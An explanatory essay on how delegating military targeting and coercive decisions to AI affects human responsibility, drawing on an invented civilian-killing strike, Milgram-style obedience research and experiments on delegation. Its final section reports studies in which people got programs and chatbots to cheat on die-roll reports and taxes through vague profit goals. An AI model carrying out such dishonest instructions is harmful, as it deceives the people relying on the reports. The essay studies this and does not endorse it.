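# Delegating lethal and coercive decisions to AI, and what it does to human responsibility

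## What does it mean to say that responsibility is diffused?

Armed forces, police and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to strike, arrest, detain or pursue for debt. Delegation means handing an AI system part or all of such a decision, whether the system only ranks the options or acts without further approval. Several people are still involved in each decision, and a common worry is that delegation diffuses their responsibility for the result. The phrase "diffusion of responsibility" comes from psychologists, who used it to explain why bystanders help less readily when others are present. Writers on AI now use it for at least four different things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

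### An invented strike

An analyst in a country at war maintains a database of buildings on enemy territory. Two years ago the analyst correctly listed a warehouse as a store for drone parts. Displaced families have since moved in, but the analyst, who maintains thousands of entries, has not rechecked this one. A company supplies the model that ranks the entries as targets, and its engineers let old records count as much as new ones. One morning the system ranks the warehouse fourth out of eighty. An approver, who must accept or reject each recommendation before it takes effect, has two minutes per target and accepts this one. A commander authorises this attack and eleven others. Months earlier a minister had told the armed forces to double the number of targets they hit each week. The missile kills nineteen people, none of them fighters.

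Everyone here can say something true in their own defence. The analyst chose no targets. The company sold a ranking and left the decision to its customer. The approver had two minutes to decide and was using a system that had usually been right. The commander relied on a list that staff had already checked. The minister had never heard of the warehouse.

The time pressure is realistic. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes another fictional strike, built from technology in current use. An analyst has three minutes to check why software has scored a man as a likely enemy fighter, and skips part of the evidence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Fewer soldiers now handle each target, which doesn't fit the simplest picture of diffusion.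 The additional people are involved earlier in the process, collecting the data and building the model.

### Feeling responsible, being responsible, having to answer

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person says they are for an outcome. Researchers can measure it by changing the situation and asking. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied how participants' judgements of responsibility were affected when a simulated AI left them six, four, two or only one possible action in a risky situation. Felt responsibility is closely related to the sense of agency, the experience of being the author of an action, which experimenters often measure indirectly from how people judge time.

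People are morally responsible for something when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, which usually requires that they had some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. They are legally accountable when the law or official rules can require them to explain, pay, or undergo discipline or punishment.

In the invented strike, feeling responsible, being morally to blame and being legally accountable do not always go together. After eighty targets at two minutes each, the approver may feel very little about the fourth, but is still to blame if the screen showed washing lines on the warehouse roof. The analyst may lie awake for years over an entry that no court ever asks about. A contribution to The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a commander's problem. An officer has ninety seconds to act on a target that AI has recommended, and must answer for the result without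 having built the system or being able to audit it fully. Having less knowledge and time would ordinarily reduce the officer's moral blame, unless the officer is at fault for accepting so little time, but the legal duty does not change.

A laboratory finding that people feel less responsible when a machine advises them does not show that they are less responsible, let alone less liable in law. Likewise, a conviction does not show that the person felt any responsibility when they approved the decision. But these kinds of responsibility do affect one another. Someone who feels that a decision is not really theirs will probably check it less carefully, and they may still have to answer for the harm that follows.

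### Four meanings of "diffused"

Sometimes the claim is only that several people share responsibility. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when at least two agents meet this condition for the same outcome. For example, the approver could have rejected the warehouse as a target, and the commander could have refused to authorise the attack. Either decision would have prevented the missile launch, so both people are responsible and responsibility is diffused.

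Naumov and Tao then prove that if two agents decide in turn, the only way to rule out diffusion is to make one of them a "dictator", able to secure any outcome alone. With more than two agents, the group may settle who the dictator is as it goes, but one agent must still end up with the whole choice. The proof assumes that each agent knows what the earlier ones did, whereas the approver knows much less, seeing a rank but not the reasons for it. The result still matters for safeguards, because a second signature on a strike creates diffusion in this sense without making the first signatory any less able to stop the strike. Sharing responsibility need not mean that anyone bears less of it. To show that nobody does in a given case, an investigator needs records of who could have stopped the attack and what each of them knew.

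A different claim is that people pass responsibility on. The approver assumes that the system has weighed the evidence, and the commander assumes that the approver has. If responsibility is passed on, one party's share falls as another's rises. An experimenter can test for this by comparing people who do something themselves with people who do it through a delegate, and a lawyer can look for a rule or contract that moves liability. A transfer to a machine fails in law. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, report that humans are responsible for legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the same principle in a draft United Nations text. But approvers can still make the transfer in their own minds, and then no one else takes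 on the responsibility they have stopped feeling.

The most serious version of the claim is that no one is responsible at all. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) describes responsibility for AI-produced killing as fragmented among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, none of whom may fully "own" the action. Taken literally, this describes shared responsibility, because a person who does not own all of an act may still own a good part of it. To establish that no one is responsible, an investigator would have to show that every contributor lacked the necessary control or knowledge. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although no human meets the conditions for it. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed, and it can arise even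 when someone is responsible. The absence of a prosecution is weak evidence for a gap, since governments have many other reasons not to prosecute their own soldiers. A gap looks unlikely in the invented strike, because somebody chose to trust old records and somebody set the time at two minutes.

Finally, responsibility can land on the wrong person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who are treated as the key decision-maker in a process they have little influence over. (A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.) A court martial that tried the approver without examining the minister's order or the engineers' choices would be an example. The evidence in such a case is that the person blamed lacked the time, information or authority to change the outcome.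 Responsibility would seem easy to locate, so an arrangement that reliably identifies someone to blame has not necessarily solved the problem.

### How much of the decision the machine takes

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, sorts military AI by whether it takes a direct part in lethal force and by how much authority moves from people to the system. The second scale has four useful steps, and the warehouse could have been destroyed at any of them.

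| Degree of delegation | What people still do | The warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Investigate, choose and act, with the output as one input | The system flags the building and staff look into it |
| Approval of each action | Accept or reject a specific proposal | The approver accepts the fourth item on the list |
| Supervision with a veto | Watch, and stop the system if they can | The missile launches in sixty seconds unless a supervisor cancels |
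| No further human action | Set the task and switch the system on | Drones search a district for depots and pick the building |

Military writers often describe a human as "in the loop" when a person must authorise force, "on the loop" when a person can only veto it, and "off the loop" when the system proceeds without human involvement or oversight. Off-the-loop systems are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed by consensus on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. The lawyer Aurel Sari examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The characterisation covers combinations of weapons and components capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Selection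 is its most important element. A United Nations transcript of the group's discussions distinguishes a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves from a category of targets within which the system determines what to hit. The characterisation still covers a weapon that chooses within such a category.

Such weapons have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 strike on a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants whom AI had identified as targets. At the November 2026 talks, countries agreed only to continue negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, left open whether any future measures would bind states.

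Most of the diplomatic effort has gone into autonomous weapons, but decision-support systems, which recommend targets, suspects or actions to a human who formally decides, matter at least as much for responsibility. One reason is that they can be used in more phases of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase, while decision support can be used in other phases too. By the time the approver sees a building proposed as a target, earlier software and people have already determined which buildings are on the list.

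The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons also depends on how people use them. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system can also become an autonomous weapon in practice if speed and automation bias turn its operator into a passive approver. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that opaque systems, and the use of statistical inference in place of qualitative judgement, weaken a decision-maker's ability to apply the law. In March 2026 the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco).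 That is true of the warehouse, but it leaves out how much deciding the human did. The proposed standard of meaningful human control is meant to address this by requiring that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to answer for its effects.

Blame is also likely to fall in different places for autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a family for a military unit, it attacks without further human approval, and the search for a responsible person starts with whoever designed, tested or launched it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody dies until a human accepts it, so an identifiable person is always close to the harm. Responsibility gaps are therefore probably the more pressing worry with autonomous weapons, and misplaced blame with decision support, though a given case could easily show both.

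### Why it matters that someone can be found

A lethal decision here means a decision to use force that may kill. A coercive decision is one by which an authority imposes something on a person whether or not they consent, such as arrest, detention or the recovery of an alleged debt. Lethal decisions are far graver, and a death cannot be reversed the way a debt can be cancelled. In both cases, the person affected did not agree to the risk and usually cannot walk away from the institution if it makes a mistake.

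Deterrence is the most familiar reason to want an identifiable human behind such decisions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that if developers expect nobody to go to prison for what a system does, and authorities struggle to fine the organisations involved, existing incentives for caution weaken. The argument offers no measurement of these incentives, but it is hard to see why the engineers in the hypothetical strike would spend money on ageing their records if they could never face any consequences.

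Redress requires something slightly different. The families of the nineteen dead need someone to admit what happened and someone able to pay, and a state can do both without singling out a culprit. A person with a wrongful debt needs an official with the power to cancel it. An identifiable institution may be enough for redress, as long as it cannot send claimants back and forth between the agency and its supplier.

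Learning from error requires people to explain what they saw and why they accepted it. This is hard to combine with deterrence, because an approver who expects a court martial has a strong reason to keep quiet about the washing lines. Investigators who want the two-minute rule changed may have a better chance if they promise the approver leniency, but the families may reasonably object.

Respect for the victim is the reason that depends least on consequences. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), from the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), holds that machines should not decide who lives or dies and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people. On one reading, this means that another person should at least have judged whether the victim should die. Naming a responsible officer afterwards would not then put things right, because the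 victim was owed someone's attention beforehand. This standard is also demanding for decision support, because an approver who accepts the warehouse as a target without looking at it gives the people inside no more consideration than if a drone had chosen the target itself.

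## What do obedience experiments show about harm done on orders or through others?

The approver in the invented strike neither chose the warehouse nor fired the missile. Psychologists have studied people in comparable positions since the early 1960s, when Stanley Milgram of Yale University began asking volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. Milgram recorded how far people would go when someone else gave the order or performed the act. More recent experiments, many by the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues, also measure how responsible people feel for the harm.

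### Milgram's teachers and their assistants

Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. The original forty were all men. According to the Open University, Milgram recruited them from the general public to study people with no direct link to research. Each acted as a "teacher" who tested a "learner" in another room on pairs of words and gave a shock for every mistake. The shocks rose from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The learner was working for Milgram and the shocks were fake, but the teacher did not know this. The experimenter had four set phrases for teachers who hesitated, and in the last he told them that they had no choice but to go on.

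Every participant in this first version gave shocks of at least 300 volts, and 65% went to 450, according to *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon fell silent. When Milgram had the learner protest aloud instead, nearly as many participants, 62.5%, went to 450 volts, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*.

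Milgram then tried many variations. In one, a second "teacher", who also worked for Milgram, pressed the switch, and the real participant only helped with the rest of the test. The participant could still have refused to help, but 92.5% stayed until the highest shock. Participants in this variation no longer gave the shock themselves, but they also sat with a peer who was willing to give it, and some may have followed the peer. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the end. Indirectness between teacher and learner was one of eight factors that influenced whether people continued, along with others such as the experimenter's legitimacy and group pressure to disobey.

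In 1974 Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann split the job of Milgram's teacher between two participants, one who passed on the experimenter's order and one who carried it out. People obeyed more when they only had to pass on the order. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude from earlier experiments that intermediaries obey harmful orders more than people who give the orders or carry them out. These findings suggest that people in the warehouse were probably more likely to obey harmful orders, since nearly all of them were intermediaries of some kind.

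These findings show how people behaved, but not why. An assistant who stays to the end may feel less responsible than someone who presses the switch, or may feel just as responsible but find it harder to know when to object.

### Did Milgram's participants stop feeling responsible?

Milgram's early publications offered several explanations for obedience, but in the 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* he settled on the "agentic state", as *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes. Milgram thought that people in this state see themselves as carrying out an authority's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. Participants would then see the experimenter as responsible.

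Milgram's own data only weakly support the idea that people who obey hand over their responsibility. After the experiment, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had disobeyed assigned most of it to themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram by pointing out that people may blame themselves afterwards for something that did not feel like their own doing at the time. They may be right, but the same doubt applies to any rating given afterwards, including ratings that seem to support Milgram.

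Critics also point to the experimenter's four set phrases. The first three were closer to requests than orders, and they usually worked. The fourth was clearly an order, and participants who heard it always refused. If the agentic state had made them instruments of the experimenter's will, they should have obeyed it. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth phrase broke an earlier promise that participants could withdraw at any time. Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the agentic state rather hard to refute, because it now fits both obeying a request and refusing an order.

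The main rival account is "engaged followership", developed by the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific project. On this view, people who do harm on orders remain responsible agents. *Shock Treatment* draws a comparison with Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to Nazi extermination camps and whom recent historians describe as zealous and inventive rather than passively obedient.

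Experiments on engaged followership have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told some participants in an online version of Milgram's task that they were advancing neuroscience, and others that they were advancing social science. The researchers expected people to work harder for neuroscience because it is the more typical "hard" science. The neuroscience group completed more trials in two studies, but a third study did not repeat the result. Grzyb and Dolinski cite other research in which people obeyed just as much when the experimenter presented the task as a commercial marketing test.

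In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar ordered 70 people to give another participant a real, mildly painful shock on 64 of 96 trials. On average, people refused to shock on about 22% of trials. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who did not. People who felt more responsible refused somewhat more often, but this result only just reached statistical significance in a model with several other predictors.

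A simpler explanation is that people dread confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski report a reanalysis of Milgram's conditions according to whether stopping required an open clash with the experimenter. On average, about 55% of participants went to the end when it did, compared with about 11% when it did not. This explanation doesn't depend on any change in how responsible people feel. It would apply well to an approver who has to tell a commander that the day's list is too long, but poorly to one who only has to click "reject" in software, because that involves no confrontation.

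Researchers who studied Milgram's archives also found that the experimenter often went beyond the four set phrases and argued with reluctant participants. The 65% therefore includes people who gave way under more pressure than the official procedure allowed. According to later scholars, as reported in a Macmillan textbook, participants were more distressed and less thoroughly debriefed than the published accounts suggested. The figure remains good evidence that ordinary people will do serious harm under instruction, but it is much weaker evidence about what they felt.

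Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change how responsible participants felt. Their version stopped at 150 volts, and half of the 80 participants taught the learner the material before testing it, which should have made them feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes. Of those who only tested the learner, 90% continued to 150 volts, compared with 77.5% of those who had taught first. The difference was not statistically significant. Those who had taught first did need prompting more often, which gives weak support to the idea that feeling responsible makes people less willing to obey.

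### Measuring agency with a clock

People asked how responsible they feel may give the answer they think they ought to give, so Caspar's experiments also measure their sense of agency indirectly. The participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimates the delay. People give shorter estimates when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move. Researchers call this shortening "intentional binding" and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Few participants would know how to adjust their estimates to look good.

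Psychologists disagree about whether the time estimates measure agency. People may judge two events to be closer together in time whenever they think one caused the other, regardless of who intended it. The comparison with the magnetic pulse cannot settle this, because the pulse both removes the intention and changes what the person perceives as the cause. Results can also depend on how the estimates are scored. Le and Caspar found that identification with the experimenter altered the pattern of estimates under one standard scoring method but not another.

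Time estimates also do not always agree with how responsible people say they feel. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants felt less responsible when an AI advised them, but the time-based measure of agency rose. Defenders of the measure can answer that an unreflective experience of acting need not match a considered judgement about responsibility. That seems fair, but then a long estimate does not show that someone would deny responsibility for a strike or would check the next target less carefully.

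### Does responsibility move up to the commander?

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, used both measures to test whether the responsibility people lose under orders passes to whoever gives them. They tested 36 women in groups of three, with each woman taking a turn as commander, agent and victim. The shocks were real, at a level the victim had found painful, and each one earned the agent five euro cents. In the free-choice condition, the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to give a shock, and the commander only watched. In the other condition, the commander stood beside the agent and told her each time what to do, and both earned money for each shock.

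| Role in the first experiment | Felt responsibility | Average estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent under orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Commander only watching | Not reported | 475 ms |

Agents rated themselves much less responsible under orders, and the commanders who gave those orders felt nearly as responsible as agents who had chosen for themselves, which suggests that responsibility moves from agent to commander. Agents' time estimates were 50 milliseconds longer under orders, which implies a weaker sense of agency. Commanders' estimates were also longer than those of free agents, and were practically the same whether they decided on the shock or only watched. The time estimates therefore suggest that responsibility disappears rather than moving to the commander.

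One possible reason is that the commanders spoke while the agents pressed a key. Caspar and her co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with 33 women, in which the commander also pressed a key and her order appeared on the agent's screen. Commanders rated their responsibility at 90% when the agent had to obey the order, 64% when the computer scrambled it so that the order on the screen matched the commander's choice only half the time, and 42% when the agent was free to ignore it. Their time estimates did not differ between the three conditions. But the researchers could no longer compare commanders with agents directly, because the commander's delay now included the time the agent took to react.

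The ratings in this second experiment closely fit a transfer of responsibility from agents to commanders. When agents had to obey, they rated their own responsibility at 37% and commanders rated theirs at 90%, for a total of 127%. When agents could choose, they rated theirs at 83% and commanders rated theirs at 42%, for a total of 125%. The close match may be partly luck, because the questionnaire didn't require the ratings to add up to a fixed total, but they give no sign that responsibility vanished.

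Caspar and colleagues trust the time estimates more than the ratings. They suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they should, whether or not they do. That could be true, but the commanders' ratings did follow how much control they had. The ratings fell when the computer scrambled their orders and fell further when the agent could ignore them. Another explanation is that the two measures concern different things. Time estimates may depend on having made the movement that produced the outcome, whereas ratings express a judgement about who decided. In that case, the commander's long estimate mainly shows that someone else pressed the last button. This seems more likely than a general loss of responsibility, though the experiments cannot rule out either explanation.

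In the first experiment, the women chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, about 32 against 29 out of 60. In the second, they chose more as free agents, about 36 against 31. The researchers had not predicted this reversal. They speculate that free agents in the second experiment could hide behind the commander's order because the victim could not know who had made the decision. If so, a person's place in the chain of command may matter less than whether anyone can trace the decision back to them.

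### When a robot carries out the order

Drones and missiles increasingly replace the soldier at the end of a chain of command. The 2022 study by Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues tested whether this affects the person giving the order. Participants acted as a commander who freely gave orders to a human, a commander who freely gave orders to a robot, or an intermediary who passed the experimenter's orders on to a human. The robot was a mechanical device that pressed whichever button the participant chose. The researchers expected that people could shift some of their responsibility to another human more easily than to a machine without intentions.

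The study had two main experiments, one in a brain scanner and one using electrodes on the head to record electrical activity. Intermediaries felt least responsible in both, at about 56%. Commanders felt more responsible with a robot than with a human only in the electrode experiment, at 86.2% against 75.6%. In the scanner experiment, the figures were 82% with a robot and 81% with a human.

The researchers collected time estimates only in the electrode experiment, where they found no difference in agency between the three positions. The statistical evidence favoured there being no difference over the experiment having missed one. But no participant gave a shock directly, so the result cannot show whether agency was equally low or equally high in all three positions.

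The study also lost a lot of data. Only 28 of the 48 people in the electrode experiment gave usable time estimates. For statistical reasons, the researchers had to drop 14 people who gave fewer than 5 or more than 55 shocks out of 60 in at least one condition. This removed people who almost never or almost always hurt the victim, and their sense of agency would have been especially interesting.

Brain responses to the victim's pain were similarly mixed. The scanner experiment found no difference between the three positions, but only 23 of its 40 participants had usable scans, and the study could have reliably detected only a large effect. Compared with these people, participants from an earlier study who had pressed the button themselves showed more activity in several regions linked to empathy and social perception. In the electrode experiment, a brain wave that responds to seeing someone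 in pain was stronger when a robot gave the shock (8.5 microvolts) than when a human did (5.1). Caspar and colleagues think this is because commanders had nobody to shift responsibility to.

None of this changed the average number of shocks, which was about 22 or 23 out of 60 with either executor. But commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, and so did those with shorter time estimates. These are only correlations, and they were inconclusive when the analysis included only commanders of a human.

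The robot result does not show that machines generally make people feel more responsible. The robot came last in the chain and added no judgement, so a commander could hardly blame it for the choice. But a system that ranks targets comes near the beginning, and the commander can defer to its ranking.

### Does training protect?

If orders weaken the sense of agency, they should do so in soldiers too, though good training might prevent it. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 junior cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students, all men. As usual, the civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The cadets' time estimates, which served as the measure of agency, were about the same in both conditions, because their agency already seemed low when they chose freely.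 It made no difference whether a uniformed officer or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 officers with about five years of training. Like the civilians, the officers showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders, but the privates and junior cadets did not. Caspar and colleagues suggest that learning to be accountable may restore the sense of agency that a strict hierarchy takes away.

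The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When participants chose freely, the officers' time estimates differed significantly from the privates' but not from the junior cadets' (p = 0.078). Under orders, the three groups' estimates did not differ significantly, so any protection the training gave was missing when people would most need it. Even under orders, officers did keep a stronger brain response to the tone that followed their action. But the study compared different people at one point in time, and the officers had far more formal education than the privates.

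The first study tested the junior cadets at the very beginning of their training, when military life had had little time to change them, so their results might suggest that the army attracts people with a weaker sense of agency. The researchers looked for personality traits that could explain the result and found no convincing evidence for any.

A later study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), reports brain scans of officer cadets and civilians who gave mild shocks freely or on orders. Both groups felt less agency under orders, and no difference between them survived statistical correction. With 19 cadets and 24 civilians, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, also said in Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* that low-ranking soldiers who only carry out orders might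 have given a different result. Participants in the commander's role also felt less agency when they were following orders, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding that free commanders and intermediaries did not differ.

Whether officers refuse harmful orders is a more practical test of their training. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 officer cadets with 56 civilians and told everyone plainly that they did not have to follow the experimenter's instructions. The cadets still refused less often than the civilians when told to give a shock, and when they did refuse, they had a weaker sense of agency than civilians who refused. The cadets who refused the most reported guilt, sadness and moral reasons, and no cadet deliberately gave shocks against instructions, so the cadets were not callous. But an army that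 expects officers to reject unlawful orders or bad recommendations cannot assume from these results that ordinary officer training is enough.

### From an experimenter to a recommendation

The shocks in Caspar's experiments were brief and mild, and the victims had agreed to them. In most experiments the victim and the agent later swapped places, and Caspar and colleagues admit this may have encouraged people to feel that responsibility was shared. The participants were mostly young adults in Belgium and the Netherlands, often a few dozen per experiment. Nobody knows whether a 50-millisecond difference in a laboratory corresponds to any difference in how an officer experiences authorising a missile strike.

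A deeper difference is that an approver who believes the warehouse holds drone parts does not feel the conflict that obedience involves. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as involving a legitimate authority, a demand the person sees as immoral, and a conflict the person resolves by complying. Unlike Milgram's teachers, who could hear that something was wrong and failed to refuse, the approver fails to find out that anything is wrong. The research on obedience applies more directly to the people around the system, such as a commander who feels unable to challenge the minister's demand for twice as many targets.

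How far the findings extend to software also depends on why people deferred to the experimenter. Blass (1999) calls the nature of the authority in Milgram's experiments "a fundamentally important question". If participants deferred to a scientist's expertise, they might defer in much the same way to software whose output seems better informed than their own judgment, but a ranked list should influence them much less if they were deferring to someone with a right to give orders.

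The closest match to an approver in these experiments is probably the agent in Caspar's second experiment of 2018 who saw an instruction on a screen and was free to ignore it. These agents went against the instruction about a third of the time and rated their own responsibility at 83%, compared with 37% for those who had to obey. That is encouraging for anyone who wants approvers to feel that the decision is theirs. But the agent could see the victim across the table, and the instruction gave her no new information. The approver sees only a rank and has to decide whether to overrule a system that may have used evidence the approver has never seen.

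## Do people who hand a task to an AI behave worse than when they act themselves?

The minister in the invented strike asked only for more targets and left others to work out how to find them. The commanders in the shock experiments could not be as vague, because they had to order every shock explicitly. Someone who sets a goal can ask for a result without mentioning the harm it may require. Researchers have studied what people do with that freedom, mostly by giving them a chance to gain a little money dishonestly or at someone else's expense.

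### Being selfish through someone else

Economists often measure selfishness with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, let players either decide the split themselves or hire an agent to decide it, over repeated rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to the explanation summarised in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), the player who delegates feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. An agent who wants to be hired again also has a reason to give the recipient little.

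Delegating doesn't always make people behave worse. In the experiment in *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), players could decide how much money to give or pass the decision to an agent, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the players who most wanted the money did not trust anyone else with it. Differences between people who delegate and people who don't may therefore reflect who chooses to delegate more than what delegating does to them.

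Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people delegate to avoid blame. Groups of four had 20 points to divide. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave 9 each to players A and B and 1 each to the other two. Player A could choose the split or let B choose. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven from the rest of the group. When A chose the unfair split, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Among A players, 56% delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could.

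The punishers still punished A somewhat for delegating. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring a player's responsibility by how much the player's action raised the probability of the unfair split. Based on the choices people made, that probability was about 39% at the start and 40% once A had delegated, so by this measure A bore about 2% of the responsibility. But A received about a quarter of the punishment given to A and the delegate, presumably because A could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't.

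In another version, A could hand the decision to a computerised die that everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose that split directly. Delegating to an object with no intentions therefore reduced the blame, though less than delegating to a person did. AI may differ from a die here, since *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that decision-makers shed guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

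### Four ways to report a die roll

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a summary of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the first two main studies, people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

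Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others passed the job to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it.

| Who or what reported | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter false numbers | 95% |
| A program following rules | Write a false rule, such as reporting a 1 as a 6 | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose example data with inflated reports | About 50% |
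| A program given a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants with a program had to use it in the first study and could choose whether to use it in the second, but the honesty rates were almost the same. In the second study, about half chose to delegate whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. Many people cheated when they had a vague method.

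Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule that turns ones into sixes has to spell out the lie. Turning a dial towards profit lets them express only a wish to earn more and leave the program to work out which numbers to change. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

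Participants could probably predict what the program would do. When the researchers showed the example data to a separate group, the most common predictions were accurate. In the interview, Nils Köbis describes follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann, in which explaining how the system worked did not reduce unethical use, but calling the setting "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit" did. If people had misunderstood the dial, an explanation should have helped. People seem to get deniability from not having to say what they want, rather than from not knowing what will happen. Someone who can foresee the result still has the knowledge that moral blame usually requires.

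The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But between a third and a half of the cheats chose maximum profit, compared with about one in six if they had chosen at random. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

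A harder problem is that some participants may have thought they were free to choose maximum profit because the experimenters had put that setting on the dial. The label "maximize cheating" would remove that apparent permission as well as the deniability, so Engelmann's result does not separate their effects. Both could apply to an official whose targeting software has a setting for producing more targets.

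It is also unclear whether participants felt less responsible, because Köbis and colleagues asked them about guilt and responsibility at the end and found no clear pattern in the answers. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to write exact rules, which the researchers had not predicted. Vagueness cannot explain that drop. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule in advance is easier than telling a lie each time a number appears.

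### Agents that cheat when told to

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with written rules. The researchers found no significant difference between what people asked of the human agent and of the chatbot.

They repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then told an agent how much of it to declare. A 35% tax went to the Red Cross. This time people asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

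When people had to put their request into words, it made little difference whether they delegated to a machine or a person. The dial made a large difference, but the researchers tested it only with a program. The experiments therefore cannot show that a minister who sets a target for software behaves worse than one who sets the same target for officers.

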